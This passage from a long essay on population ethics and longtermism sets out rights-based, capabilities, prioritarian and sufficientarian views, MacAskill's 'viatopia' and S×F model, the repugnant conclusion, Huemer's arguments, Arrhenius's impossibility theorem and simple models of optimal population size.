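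Regan's view avoids some of the problems that worried Dearnaley. On his view, wolves can't violate a deer's rights because they can't understand moral rules, so people have no duty to protect deer from them. But this also means the view gives a planner little guidance about wild animals, since people don't cause most of their suffering. A theory of rights can identify what people must not do to animals without settling which of two distant futures is better for them.

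In "Justice for Animals" (2023), Martha Nussbaum judges how well animals' lives go by what they are able to do and be, which she calls the capabilities approach. She argues that every sentient animal should have the opportunity to live a life characteristic of its kind, up to a reasonable threshold. For an elephant, this includes company and room to roam as well as food and freedom from pain. In her view, more of one capability doesn't make up for the lack of another, so extra food doesn't compensate for keeping an elephant alone. Nussbaum praises a 2016 ruling in which an American appeals court found that regulators had done too little to protect whales from naval sonar. The noise can disrupt feeding, breeding and migration even when it doesn't injure the whales.

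Nussbaum's approach is a form of sufficientarianism, the view that what matters most is that everyone has enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a version about how much money people have in 1987. If enough means a welfare of at least 10, the mine is unacceptable, because it pushes 20,000 people below the line to benefit others who are well above it. But it is hard to say where the line should be, or why a tiny improvement that lifts one person over it should matter more than a huge improvement for those just above it.

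A further problem is that a threshold, though a reasonable demand for elephants and farm pigs, can't be a right for every wild fish. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, and if the population is stable, only about two of her young will survive to breed. If the young fish can feel, the right would cover them too, but almost none of them will have a life characteristic of an adult cod, and no policy could give it to them all.

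### Keeping the total but limiting how people pursue it

One could rank futures by total welfare and treat rights as constraints on how people may bring them about. The mine would then produce a better outcome, but the government would have no right to open it. Greaves and MacAskill allow for such constraints. Robert Nozick discussed a mixed position, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which would give rights to the miners but not to the pigs. He doubted that it was adequate.

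Constraints are a good answer to the complaint that maximisers would violate people's rights today, but they help less in choosing between futures. Suppose one policy will lead later governments to open mines that use forced labour, and another will not. Today's planners would not be forcing anyone to work, so a constraint against doing so would not rule out the first policy. If the mines raise total welfare and the planners rank outcomes only by that total, they have to call the future with the mines better. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to count something besides total welfare when ranking outcomes.

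Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more if the person who receives it is badly off, does change the result. The square roots in the table give this extra weight, and the mine comes out worse. But if the mine benefited more than about 1.4 million people, the sum of square roots would favour it too. Prioritarians also reject the fair lottery, although it raises everyone's expected welfare. Another difficulty is that priority to the worse off could require people to spend enormous sums on mice, since even a mouse with the best life a mouse can have may be worse off than almost any human.

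Someone could refuse to decide the matter by numbers at all. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon would rescue Jones at once, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his. By this reasoning, the miners' claims take priority however many people benefit, since each miner loses 45 and nobody else gains more than 1. Regan similarly thought that many small harms could not outweigh one grave harm, but that numbers count when the harms are comparable. If either fifty miners or one must die, he would spare the fifty.

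This protects individuals strongly against trivial gains, but less against the vast numbers in longtermist arguments, where the stakes for each future person may be a whole life. Many people think rights can give way to prevent a sufficiently great disaster, such as the deaths of a million people. But a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10²⁴ people saves 10¹⁵ in expectation, which is a billion times that threshold. If we judge by expected numbers, almost any right could give way to a speculative plan for the far future. A safer rule would require that the disaster be likely and that violating the right be the only way to prevent it, though its defenders must accept that it sometimes forbids the option with the highest expected value.

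### Caring less about distant people

Some philosophers deny that we should care as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries. Distance in time alone is a poor reason to care less. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener supposes that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. People would still have just as much reason to buy a present for their partner's birthday tomorrow, even though it would be a thousand years away.

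Relationships are a better reason to care less about distant generations. Mogensen has suggested that a generation may be more closely related to the next one than to those far ahead, as people are closer to their grandchildren than to their great-grandchildren. Riedener points out that this doesn't justify caring little about distant generations, because even our most distant descendants are no less related to us than strangers alive today, and we ought to care considerably about strangers. If we could help a quadrillion (10¹⁵) strangers, that would outweigh almost anything else.

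Riedener therefore offers two reasons to care less about far-future people than about living strangers. He assumes that a good life depends partly on goods such as friendship and achievement, and that in a million years these will have taken forms we can't imagine. Perhaps people will sense magnetic fields and enjoy performances in which magnets move around them. His first reason is that it would be inauthentic to devote ourselves to goods we can't appreciate. He compares this to a Zen teacher who finds meditation tedious and would rather dance. His second is that helping people remotely and indirectly in the far future would give our own lives less meaning than helping people now. He still thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do.

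These reasons are about what people should do, so they don't challenge the use of total welfare to rank futures. They would also have to be extraordinarily strong to outweigh the combined claims of so many future people. Riedener's example is a choice between helping Ukraine, with its 43 million people, and reducing the risk from advanced AI. If reducing that risk would help 10¹⁵ people in expectation, and everyone stood to gain equally, one Ukrainian would have to count for as much as 23 million future people to justify helping Ukraine. Riedener's conclusion is easier to defend if, like Scanlon, we don't simply add up claims.

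The appeal to authenticity could also be used against other animals, since we can't fully appreciate what is good in the life of a bat or an octopus. But we understand pain much better than magnet performances. A person who has no idea what will delight people in a million years can still genuinely want them not to starve or be tortured. Riedener's argument for caring less about the distant future is therefore stronger for unfamiliar pleasures than for suffering.

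## The case for not fixing a target yet

People who want to maximise welfare and people who put nature or rights first all think they know roughly what makes a future good. A planner who isn't sure which of them to believe could aim instead for a society that is able to find out. MacAskill, who defended strong longtermism with Greaves, makes the fullest case for this aim in *Better Futures* (2025), which includes essays he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to one picture of them today would be a great mistake.

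### Surviving and flourishing

Longtermists have mostly tried to make sure humanity has a future, while MacAskill asks how good that future is likely to be. The expected value of the future is S × F. S is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe that would leave the future almost worthless. F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best humanity could feasibly achieve.

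MacAskill illustrates this with figures close to his own views. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

| Chance of survival (S) | Value if humanity survives (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a perfect future | Ratio |
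|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

In the first row, raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. But the ratios compare solving each problem completely, and nobody knows how to guarantee a perfect future. If the same effort would close 36 times as large a share of the survival gap as of the gap in F, the two kinds of work are equally valuable. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

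The ratios also depend on F being low. If surviving futures were typically 90% as good as the best, making survival certain would add 18 points, while making surviving futures perfect would add only 8. So the argument works only if we have some reason to think that a future without a catastrophe would still fall far short of the best.

### How a good world could lose most of its value

MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to measure the value of a future. Extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble with an even chance of either, and they call any future that scores higher "mostly great".

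They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Most people would surely refuse to swap this world for a coin toss between extinction and something even better, which implies that it is mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this judgement is probably wrong, because such a world could lose most of its potential value through a single mistake while everyone in it remained content.

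The mistake might be about population size. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so on the total view a future with only a hundred billion people would achieve almost none of the value it could. On a critical-level view, the value a life adds is its welfare minus some fixed positive level, so a vast population of happy but very short lives could be worse than no population at all. Nobody would complain in either case, since people who never exist can't object and the short-lived people would be happy.

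Digital minds create a similar problem. If people own them as they now own software, these minds might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffered. If they get full voting rights, they could soon control society, because they could multiply faster than humans. That would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important.

The common-sense utopia looks safer for animals because it contains so little suffering. But someone still has to decide what to do with other planets. Some environmentalists, and some people who care most about preventing suffering, would leave most of the universe as a permanent nature reserve. Others think a planet full of flourishing lives is better than bare rock, and would see the reserve as an enormous waste.

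The practical implications of theories of welfare could diverge too. Today hedonists and objective list theorists can support much the same policies, since health and education are good for people on either theory. If people could design new minds, a hedonist might fill the universe with blissful machines, and an objective list theorist might find almost nothing of value there.

These are only possibilities, but history gives some reason to take them seriously. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or similar wrongs, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that animal suffering on today's farms may cancel most or all of the gains in human welfare. But past societies eventually abandoned some of these practices, so history is stronger evidence that people easily make grave moral errors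 than that those errors last.

### Multiplying the factors

To show how one flaw could do so much damage, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a toy model. Suppose the value of the future depends on N factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor scores somewhere between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely and no factor affecting another, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. Each factor averages ½, so the expected value is

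½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2⁻ᴺ.

With five factors, the mean score is 1/32, or about 0.03. Only a quarter of futures score above 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48. Another example is a future that does well on five of six factors but scores 0.03 on the sixth. The average of its factor scores is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

The total view multiplies the number of lives by their average welfare, so a huge population adds nothing if its lives have no value. Multiplying can also make sense within a single life, since severe depression can spoil a life that is otherwise going very well.

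But the result depends heavily on how one chooses the factors. Splitting one factor into two independent ones halves the expected value, although the world hasn't changed. Averaging the five scores instead of multiplying them gives 0.5. The factors may also be correlated, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well will probably treat animals well too. If all five always had the same score, the expected value would be about 0.17, more than five times the value for independent factors. And if each factor averaged 0.9, five independent factors would give 0.59. The model illustrates how fragile a good future could be, but we can't use it to estimate how good the future will be.

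The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, because no score can fall below zero. Letting only average welfare range from −1 to 1 is a better repair than letting every factor go negative, because two terrible scores would then multiply to make a good one. With this change, the expected value is zero, however many other factors there are. High scores on the other factors, such as population size, make a bad future worse, as with the farm animals in the Crowded future. MacAskill takes such futures seriously and would give suffering perhaps four to ten times the weight of happiness. He still suspects that making good futures better is the higher priority, because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something terrible, but he is far from certain.

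### Whether value has a ceiling

The width of the target also depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, such as the total view, twice the resources used equally well produce twice the value. A mostly great future must then use most of the resources humanity can reach, and use them in nearly the best possible way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best uses are probably far better than almost all others. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is weak evidence about what future minds could feel.

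Bounded views set a ceiling on value, which seems to make the target much easier to hit. Suppose x star systems' worth of excellent lives have a value of x/(1 + x). The common-sense utopia, which fills about one star system, then scores 0.5, and a flourishing galaxy scores almost 1.

Suffering complicates this. One method applies the formula to good and bad things separately, then subtracts the bad from the good. Under this method, a civilisation spread over all 10²² stars within reach, with one star system's worth of misery, scores 1 − 0.5, or very slightly less. Misery in one part in 10²² halves the civilisation's value, so the target is narrow again.

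The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, which gives the same civilisation a score of almost 1. But a civilisation with a million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by happiness elsewhere, scores 0, the same as extinction. Adding a single happy star system raises its score to 0.5, a jump that MacAskill and Moorhouse find implausibly large.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe, including any aliens, doesn't make the target easier to hit either. Humanity could move the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and over that distance the curve is almost straight.

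They conclude that most plausible moral views set a narrow target. But linear views are fanatical. They rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which is at least as strange as that jump. Someone who finds this ranking absurd has as much reason to keep a ceiling on value, and accept its oddities, as to give up the idea that the common-sense utopia is mostly great.

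### Uncertainty between moral theories

A planner who is unsure about these theories might try to average them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious policy with an ambitious one. The cautious policy has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious policy has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. The table uses their illustrative values for three theories, with the value of a near-best future set to 1.

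| | Linear view | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling but no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value of the terrible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| **Cautious policy** | 0.05 | **0.77** | **0.77** |
| **Ambitious policy** | **0.60** | 0.60 | −999 |

If the planner gives each theory a one-third chance of being right, the cautious policy averages 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three theories. When MacAskill and Moorhouse match the theories in pairs, according to what each pair seems to agree on, the ambitious policy scores far higher. A statistical method makes the two policies nearly equal. So a planner can't avoid choosing a target just by averaging the candidates, because the choice of method can determine which policy scores higher.

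### Viatopia

MacAskill would aim for what he calls "viatopia", from the Latin for "by way of". He introduced the word in 2025 and explained it more fully in Forethought's essay *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society that is well placed to reach an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. It is not itself an ideal society. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can see that a good education will keep options open.

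MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but later generations have usually found such ideals repellent. Others would solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill likes much about this approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, is more sympathetic to utopians and argues that people need visions of a good society but should pursue them pragmatically and with humility.

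Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. *Viatopia* suggests equivalents for a whole society, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also need ways for people to reflect on their values and for better arguments to win over time. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

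The list isn't entirely neutral between targets. Most people would want to avoid a catastrophe, whatever their target. But material abundance isn't obviously useful to someone who thinks, as Callicott did in 1980, that there are already far too many people. It could also leave farm animals worse off if richer people eat more meat.

### Locking in a mistake

Keeping options open matters most when a decision may be permanent. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) expect that people may soon make lasting decisions about world government, the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. They oppose Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

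In MacAskill and Assadi's example, small terrorist groups can make biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If a future in which humanity survives without this government is worth 100, refusing to create it has an expected value of 99, and creating it has a value of 95. Bostrom's rule still favours creating it. The percentages are invented, and swapping them would reverse the result, but the example shows that reducing the risk of extinction can lower the expected value of the future. MacAskill and Assadi suggest making major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and temporarily banning anyone from claiming resources in space.

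A society that kept its options open might still choose badly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, compares people who agree today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but slight differences in direction will put them far apart after a hundred miles. Some people may also learn what is good and not care, or prefer not to learn it. MacAskill once thought a future in which humanity survives would achieve less than 1% of its possible value on average, and now puts the figure at 5–10%.

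Other species face a further difficulty because they can't protest, strike or argue for themselves, as many groups of people did to win better treatment. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day are one example. Digital minds might not complain either, if their makers designed them to enjoy servitude. During the deliberation, these beings would depend on human sympathy, much as animals do under the human-only target.

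### What waiting costs

Bostrom's reason for putting care before speed also applies to reflection, since a century spent on it would use up only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. A century that added a 1% risk of extinction would still be worthwhile if it raised the value of a surviving future from 10% to just over 10.1% of the best possible. The required improvement is small, but nobody has shown that a century of reflection would achieve it.

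Delay would do much more harm to those alive in the meantime. If people went on killing 80 billion land animals a year, they would kill eight trillion during a century of reflection. But a planner doesn't have to postpone every decision. People could close the worst farms now and reopen them if they later concluded that hens don't matter, whereas they couldn't easily recall settlers from other stars. Uncertainty about the target is a reason to delay irreversible choices, but it is a poor reason to continue a practice that may be terrible and that people could stop at any time.

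Delay also needs enforcement. To keep everyone from settling space, some authority would need power over anyone able to launch a spacecraft, and it might never give up that power. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a society too anxious about moral error could become meddling and paranoid, and stifle the freedom that moral progress requires.

### Leaving the question to a machine

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, should do what humans would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes including all sentient beings, because otherwise animals and digital minds would count only as much as those better-informed humans cared about them. For example, the machine would model what a squirrel would want if it could reflect. New beings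 would get a say once they existed, so the wishes of any that were suffering would count against whatever caused their suffering. Only existing beings would influence which new ones the machine created, which is meant to stop it from filling the world with minds that are easy to satisfy.

Dearnaley worries that if every creature counted equally, some 20 quadrillion ants would outweigh humanity, and the machine might let people die out because the resources that support one person could support millions of ants. Moret claims only that there are strong reasons for the proposal, which other reasons might outweigh. For instance, a machine that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and fail to notice their suffering. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, fears that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs. MacAskill told 80,000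 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AI systems should have at most a broad and uncontroversial vision of good outcomes, and should not promote a particular moral view. That would leave more room to correct a mistake, but a vision uncontroversial among humans might well leave out the interests of animals such as hens.

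## How many people there should be

Some decisions about population can't wait until people agree on a target. Governments already influence how many children people have, through schools, housing, taxes and contraception, and each birth changes who will live for centuries afterwards. On the total view, creating a person with a good life improves the future as much as adding the same amount of welfare to lives that would exist anyway. Many people who accept adding up welfare for a fixed population find this much harder to believe.

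### The repugnant conclusion

Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. If 1.1 trillion people instead had lives only just worth living, each with a welfare of 1, the total would be 1.1 trillion, so their world would be better on the total view. Derek Parfit named this kind of result the repugnant conclusion in "Reasons and Persons" (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) opens with his formulation, which concerns populations we can imagine, whether or not they could exist. The same arithmetic applies to other species, and the larger population might be insects.

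Giving up the total view is the obvious response, but Parfit also reached the conclusion by steps that do not assume it:

- A has ten billion people at 100.
- A+ has the same ten billion people at 100 and another ten billion at 50, who live so far away that neither group knows about the other.
- B has the same twenty billion people as A+, all at 80.

The extra people in A+ harm nobody and are glad to be alive, so A+ seems no worse than A. B seems better than A+, because it has a higher average (80 against 75), a higher total and no inequality. B therefore seems better than A. The same two steps lead from B to forty billion people at 64, and after twenty rounds there are about ten quadrillion people at 1.2.

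Parfit thought A+ might be no worse than A without being as good as A, in which case B need not be better than A. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes this gap by making the first step good for everyone in A. His argument can lead straight from the ten billion excellent lives to the 1.1 trillion barely good ones:

| | People | Welfare of each | Total (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
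| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 |
| A+ | 10 billion, plus 1,090 billion | 101, and 0.05 | 1,064.5 |
| Z | 1,100 billion | 1 | 1,100 |

Everyone in A is better off in A+, which also adds people whose lives are barely worth living. Moving from A+ to Z raises both total and average welfare and makes everyone equally well off. Anyone who denies that Z is better than A must therefore deny that A+ is better than A, that Z is better than A+, or that "better than" is transitive.

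A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. The usual reply is that someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but poorer. Rejecting the second step is also unattractive, since hardly anyone thinks equality makes things worse, so most critics reject the first step.

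Huemer thinks our dislike of Z is a mistake and offers several explanations for it. We may be asking which world we would rather live in, which ignores how many people each contains. We are also bad at multiplying small amounts. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. And it is hard to imagine a life barely worth living without imagining one that is slightly bad.

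These are good reasons to distrust a quick reaction to Z. But they also weaken Huemer's first step, because nobody can picture 1,090 billion lives at a level of 0.05 any better than they can picture Z. Someone who is unsure whether such lives are good should also be unsure whether adding them is harmless.

### Other ways to score a population

The table applies four views to the same two populations. In the variable-value formula, n is the number of people in billions. All the scores except the averages are in billions of units.

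| View | Score | 10 billion at 100 | 1.1 trillion at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of welfare | 1,000 | **1,100** |
| Average | Sum of welfare ÷ number of people | **100** | 1 |
| Critical level of 10 | Sum of (welfare − 10) | **900** | −9,900 |
| Variable value | Average × 10n/(n + 10) | **500** | 9.9 |

Only the total view ranks the larger population higher. It also implies something worse, which philosophers call the very repugnant conclusion. If ten billion people live in torment at −100 and three trillion live at 1, the total is two trillion, twice the total for the ten billion excellent lives.

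The average view avoids this, but it implies that one person at 101 is better than ten billion people at 100. It also implies that it can be better to create miserable people than happy ones. If ten billion people already live at 100, adding a billion miserable people at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten billion people at 50 lowers it to 75. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues point out in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) that, on the average view, a world of ten extremely unhappy people also gets better if an eleventh arrives who is slightly less unhappy than the rest.

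Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed variable-value views in the 1980s as a compromise, though Ng prefers the total view. On these views, each extra life adds less as the population grows. In the table's version, the multiplier rises almost in step with the number of people when the population is small, but it never exceeds 10. For a very large population, the view therefore works much like the average view and also leads to the sadistic conclusion. Oddly, it also makes the value of having a child today depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were, even if this makes no difference to the child or anyone else now alive.

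Huemer also questions why lives should lose value as they become more numerous. An extra $100 matters less to a millionaire because it adds less to their welfare, but this explanation can't apply to welfare itself.

On a critical-level view with a level of 10, the 1.1 trillion people at 1 score −9,900. Ten billion people in torment at −100 score only −1,100, so their world counts as better than one in which everybody is glad to be alive. Blackorby and Donaldson, whose model of farm animals uses a critical level, accept this result, as does their colleague Walter Bossert. Huemer finds it much harder to believe than the repugnant conclusion. The view could avoid this result by letting lives between 0 and 10 make no difference to the score, but then raising someone from 2 to 9 would not make the world better.

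A milder version of the repugnant conclusion also remains, since ten trillion people at a welfare level of 10.1 score 1,000, more than the ten billion at 100. Whether this is a serious objection depends on what life is like at level 10. If it is a decent life with friends and enough to eat, many people could accept the result.

### The non-identity problem

The American philosopher Jan Narveson thought the mistake was to treat people as containers for welfare. He was in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". On a person-affecting view like this, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Z is therefore no better than A. The original ten billion are much worse off in Z, and the others can't be better off than if they had never existed, because people who never exist have no level of welfare.

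Parfit tested this idea with a choice between depleting resources and conserving them. Depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries and then much worse for a long time, though still worth living. As in Wilkinson's comparison of two futures, the choice also affects who is born. Few people today could claim they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. After two centuries of depletion, nobody alive would have been born under conservation.

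Suppose that ten billion people then live at a welfare level of 40, whereas conservation would have led to ten billion different people at 80. Depletion didn't make the people at 40 worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think depletion is the worse choice, so an outcome can apparently be worse without being worse for anyone.

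Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This gives the right answer in the example, but it doesn't apply when the numbers differ. If depletion led to 25 billion people with a welfare of 40 each, their total would be 1,000 billion, against 800 billion under conservation. The total view would then favour depletion and the average view conservation, so we would still need to choose between the two views.

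Someone could keep the person-affecting view by saying that existence itself can benefit a person. Huemer defends this by comparing never existing with dying. If you die tonight, you will have no welfare next year, but it still makes sense to prefer another good year. However, someone who dies has existed and can lose something, unlike a child who is never conceived. And if existence is a benefit, every extra person with a barely good life gains from living, so the person-affecting view no longer gives a clear reason to reject Z.

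Neutrality is also hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 50, have the same child with a welfare of 80, or have no child. If having the child is exactly as good as not having one in both cases, then the two outcomes with the child must be equally good, but the child is better off at 80. Defenders can say that having a child and not having one cannot be compared, rather than that they are exactly equal. This avoids the contradiction, but it leaves a planner with no ranking in many of the choices where one would be most useful.

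### Creating happy and miserable people

Neutrality is much less attractive when the new lives are bad. Huemer imagines a change that slightly improves life for everyone now alive and creates ten billion people in constant agony. If existing can't be worse for someone than never existing, the change counts as an improvement.

Many philosophers therefore hold that the misery a child would suffer is a strong reason not to create it, while the happiness it would enjoy is at most a weak reason to create it. This view is known as the asymmetry. It fits how most people think about having children, since few would say a couple wrongs a child by using contraception.

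It is hard to explain why creating a miserable child would be wrong but not creating a happy one wouldn't be. One explanation is that a miserable child can complain about being alive, whereas a happy child who never exists can't complain about anything. But a happy child who is born may be glad to be alive, and it isn't clear why complaints should count when gladness does not.

The asymmetry also challenges the idea that humanity should continue. Every generation will include some miserable lives. If happy lives don't offset them, each new generation makes the world worse, and early extinction would be an improvement. Defenders of the asymmetry dispute this argument. They could say, for example, that happy lives can offset miserable ones even though they don't give us a reason to create more people.

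Huemer suspects that the asymmetry comes from a bias towards people who already exist. In his example, Jon and Mary are considering having a third child, who would have a good life but make the couple slightly worse off. A friend tells them it would be better not to. Twenty years later, the same friend meets their daughter Sally and says it would have been better if she had never been born. The first remark sounds reasonable and the second outrageous, yet the friend appears to be making the same claim about the same two possible worlds.

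Huemer concludes that the first remark was wrong. But the friend's second remark may shock us because it is cruel to Sally, who is sitting at the table, and a cruel remark can still be true. Even if Huemer is right, it doesn't follow that Jon and Mary had a duty to have Sally. Someone who accepts the total view as a ranking can leave such decisions to parents.

### An impossibility theorem

Philosophers have been looking for a better theory since Parfit's book appeared, and Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems about why the search is so difficult. One of them shows that no ranking of populations can meet all five of these conditions, provided that "better than" carries over from step to step:

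- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the equal population is better.
- Lifting enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones is at least as good as a slight gain for one other person.
- A slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if it lifts enough worse-off people to the level that person falls to.
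- There is some number of lives, at some level of misery, such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many.
- Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

Each condition looks modest by itself. The total view fails the fifth, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones. The average, critical-level and variable-value views all fail the fourth.

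The theorem shows that one unattractive implication isn't enough to refute the total view, though it doesn't show that the view is true. Valuing other things besides welfare doesn't avoid the problem either. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) stress in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that it affects every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal. People who defend rights or wild nature therefore need an answer too if they also care how well people live.

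*What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021) has 29 signatories, including Broome, Greaves, MacAskill and Ord, who agree that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the repugnant conclusion. Spears (2021), one of the signatories, explains that their reasons differ. Some think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but wouldn't mind if it were, and others think it makes no sense.

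Several readers of Spears's summary objected that the statement resembled a petition, with famous names instead of new arguments. Spears replied that it takes a substantive position and that joint statements are normal in fields that advise on policy. The readers are right that 29 signatures add little to the arguments. But the statement's main point is reasonable, because *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) reports formal proofs that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion always means giving up some other principle. The same leniency could excuse the critical-level view, however, so it doesn't settle which theory to accept.

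### The best number when resources are limited

The repugnant conclusion assumes that the larger population has enough resources to keep 1.1 trillion people alive. A real planner has limited resources, so adding people may leave less for everyone else. A simple model shows what the different views recommend when resources are limited.

Suppose that a fixed quantity of resources R is shared equally among N people, so that each consumes c = R/N. Let c₀ be the consumption at which life is just worth living, and let each person's welfare be ln(c/c₀), the natural logarithm of consumption relative to that level. Welfare is then zero at c₀, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. The total is

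N × ln(R/(N·c₀)).

Adding one person raises the total by that person's welfare, ln(c/c₀), but the newcomer's share c comes from everyone else. A small unit of consumption is worth 1/c to each person, so the others together lose c × 1/c = 1. Adding people therefore raises the total as long as welfare per person is above 1. The total peaks where ln(c/c₀) = 1, so c = e·c₀, or about 2.7 times the level at which life is just worth living.

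The table assumes enough resources to keep about 27.2 billion people at exactly c₀. Its last column gives the score on a critical-level view with a level of 1.

| People (billions) | Consumption (multiples of c₀) | Welfare of each | Total | Score with critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2 | **3.3** | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 3.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 7.4 | **3.7** |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.0 | **10.0** | 0 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 6.1 | −13.9 |
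| 27.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −27.2 |

If the critical level is a, each newcomer has to gain 1 + a to be worth adding, so the best consumption rises to c₀·e^(1+a). When a is 1, that is about 7.4 times c₀, and the best population falls from 10 billion to 3.7 billion. On the average view, a billion people are better than 3.7 billion, and a million would be better still. The model ignores that a very small population couldn't run hospitals or universities.

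So the total view doesn't recommend filling the Earth with people whose lives are barely worth living. Huemer makes the same point with graphs. But an income 2.7 times the minimum for a life worth living may not be very comfortable. If life becomes worth living at $1,000 a year, the best income is about $2,700. If it becomes worth living at $10,000, the best income is about $27,000 and the best population is only a tenth as large. Nobody knows at what income life becomes worth living.

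The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If welfare is √(c/c₀) − 1, the best consumption per person is 4 times c₀. If it is 1 − c₀/c, which levels off sooner, the best consumption is twice c₀. If welfare rises in direct proportion to consumption above c₀, the total is highest with as few people as possible, because each person uses up c₀ before gaining any welfare.

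People also produce resources and ideas. Huemer describes the economist Julian Simon's view that a larger population would speed up technical progress and make everyone richer. Suppose that resources grow with the square root of the population, so that doubling the population increases them by about 41%. A newcomer now lowers the others' combined welfare by only half a unit, so total welfare is highest when each person has a welfare of ½ and consumes about 1.65 times c₀. The best population is then larger than it would be with fixed resources, but the average person in it is poorer. Crowding eventually becomes a problem unless resources grow at least as fast as the population.

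Huemer thinks it most likely that average welfare rises with population at first and later falls. Even then, a planner who wants the highest total welfare would choose a larger population than the one with the highest average, because adding a person at that point doesn't make the others worse off and adds a life worth living.

### What people think about population size

Each theory conflicts with some intuition, so it matters how widely people share these intuitions. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants, using a scale from −100 for the worst imaginable suffering to +100 for the greatest bliss. In one experiment, participants considered a world of a million people at zero. On average, they thought that adding one person at +100 would improve the world about as much as adding one at −100 would worsen it.

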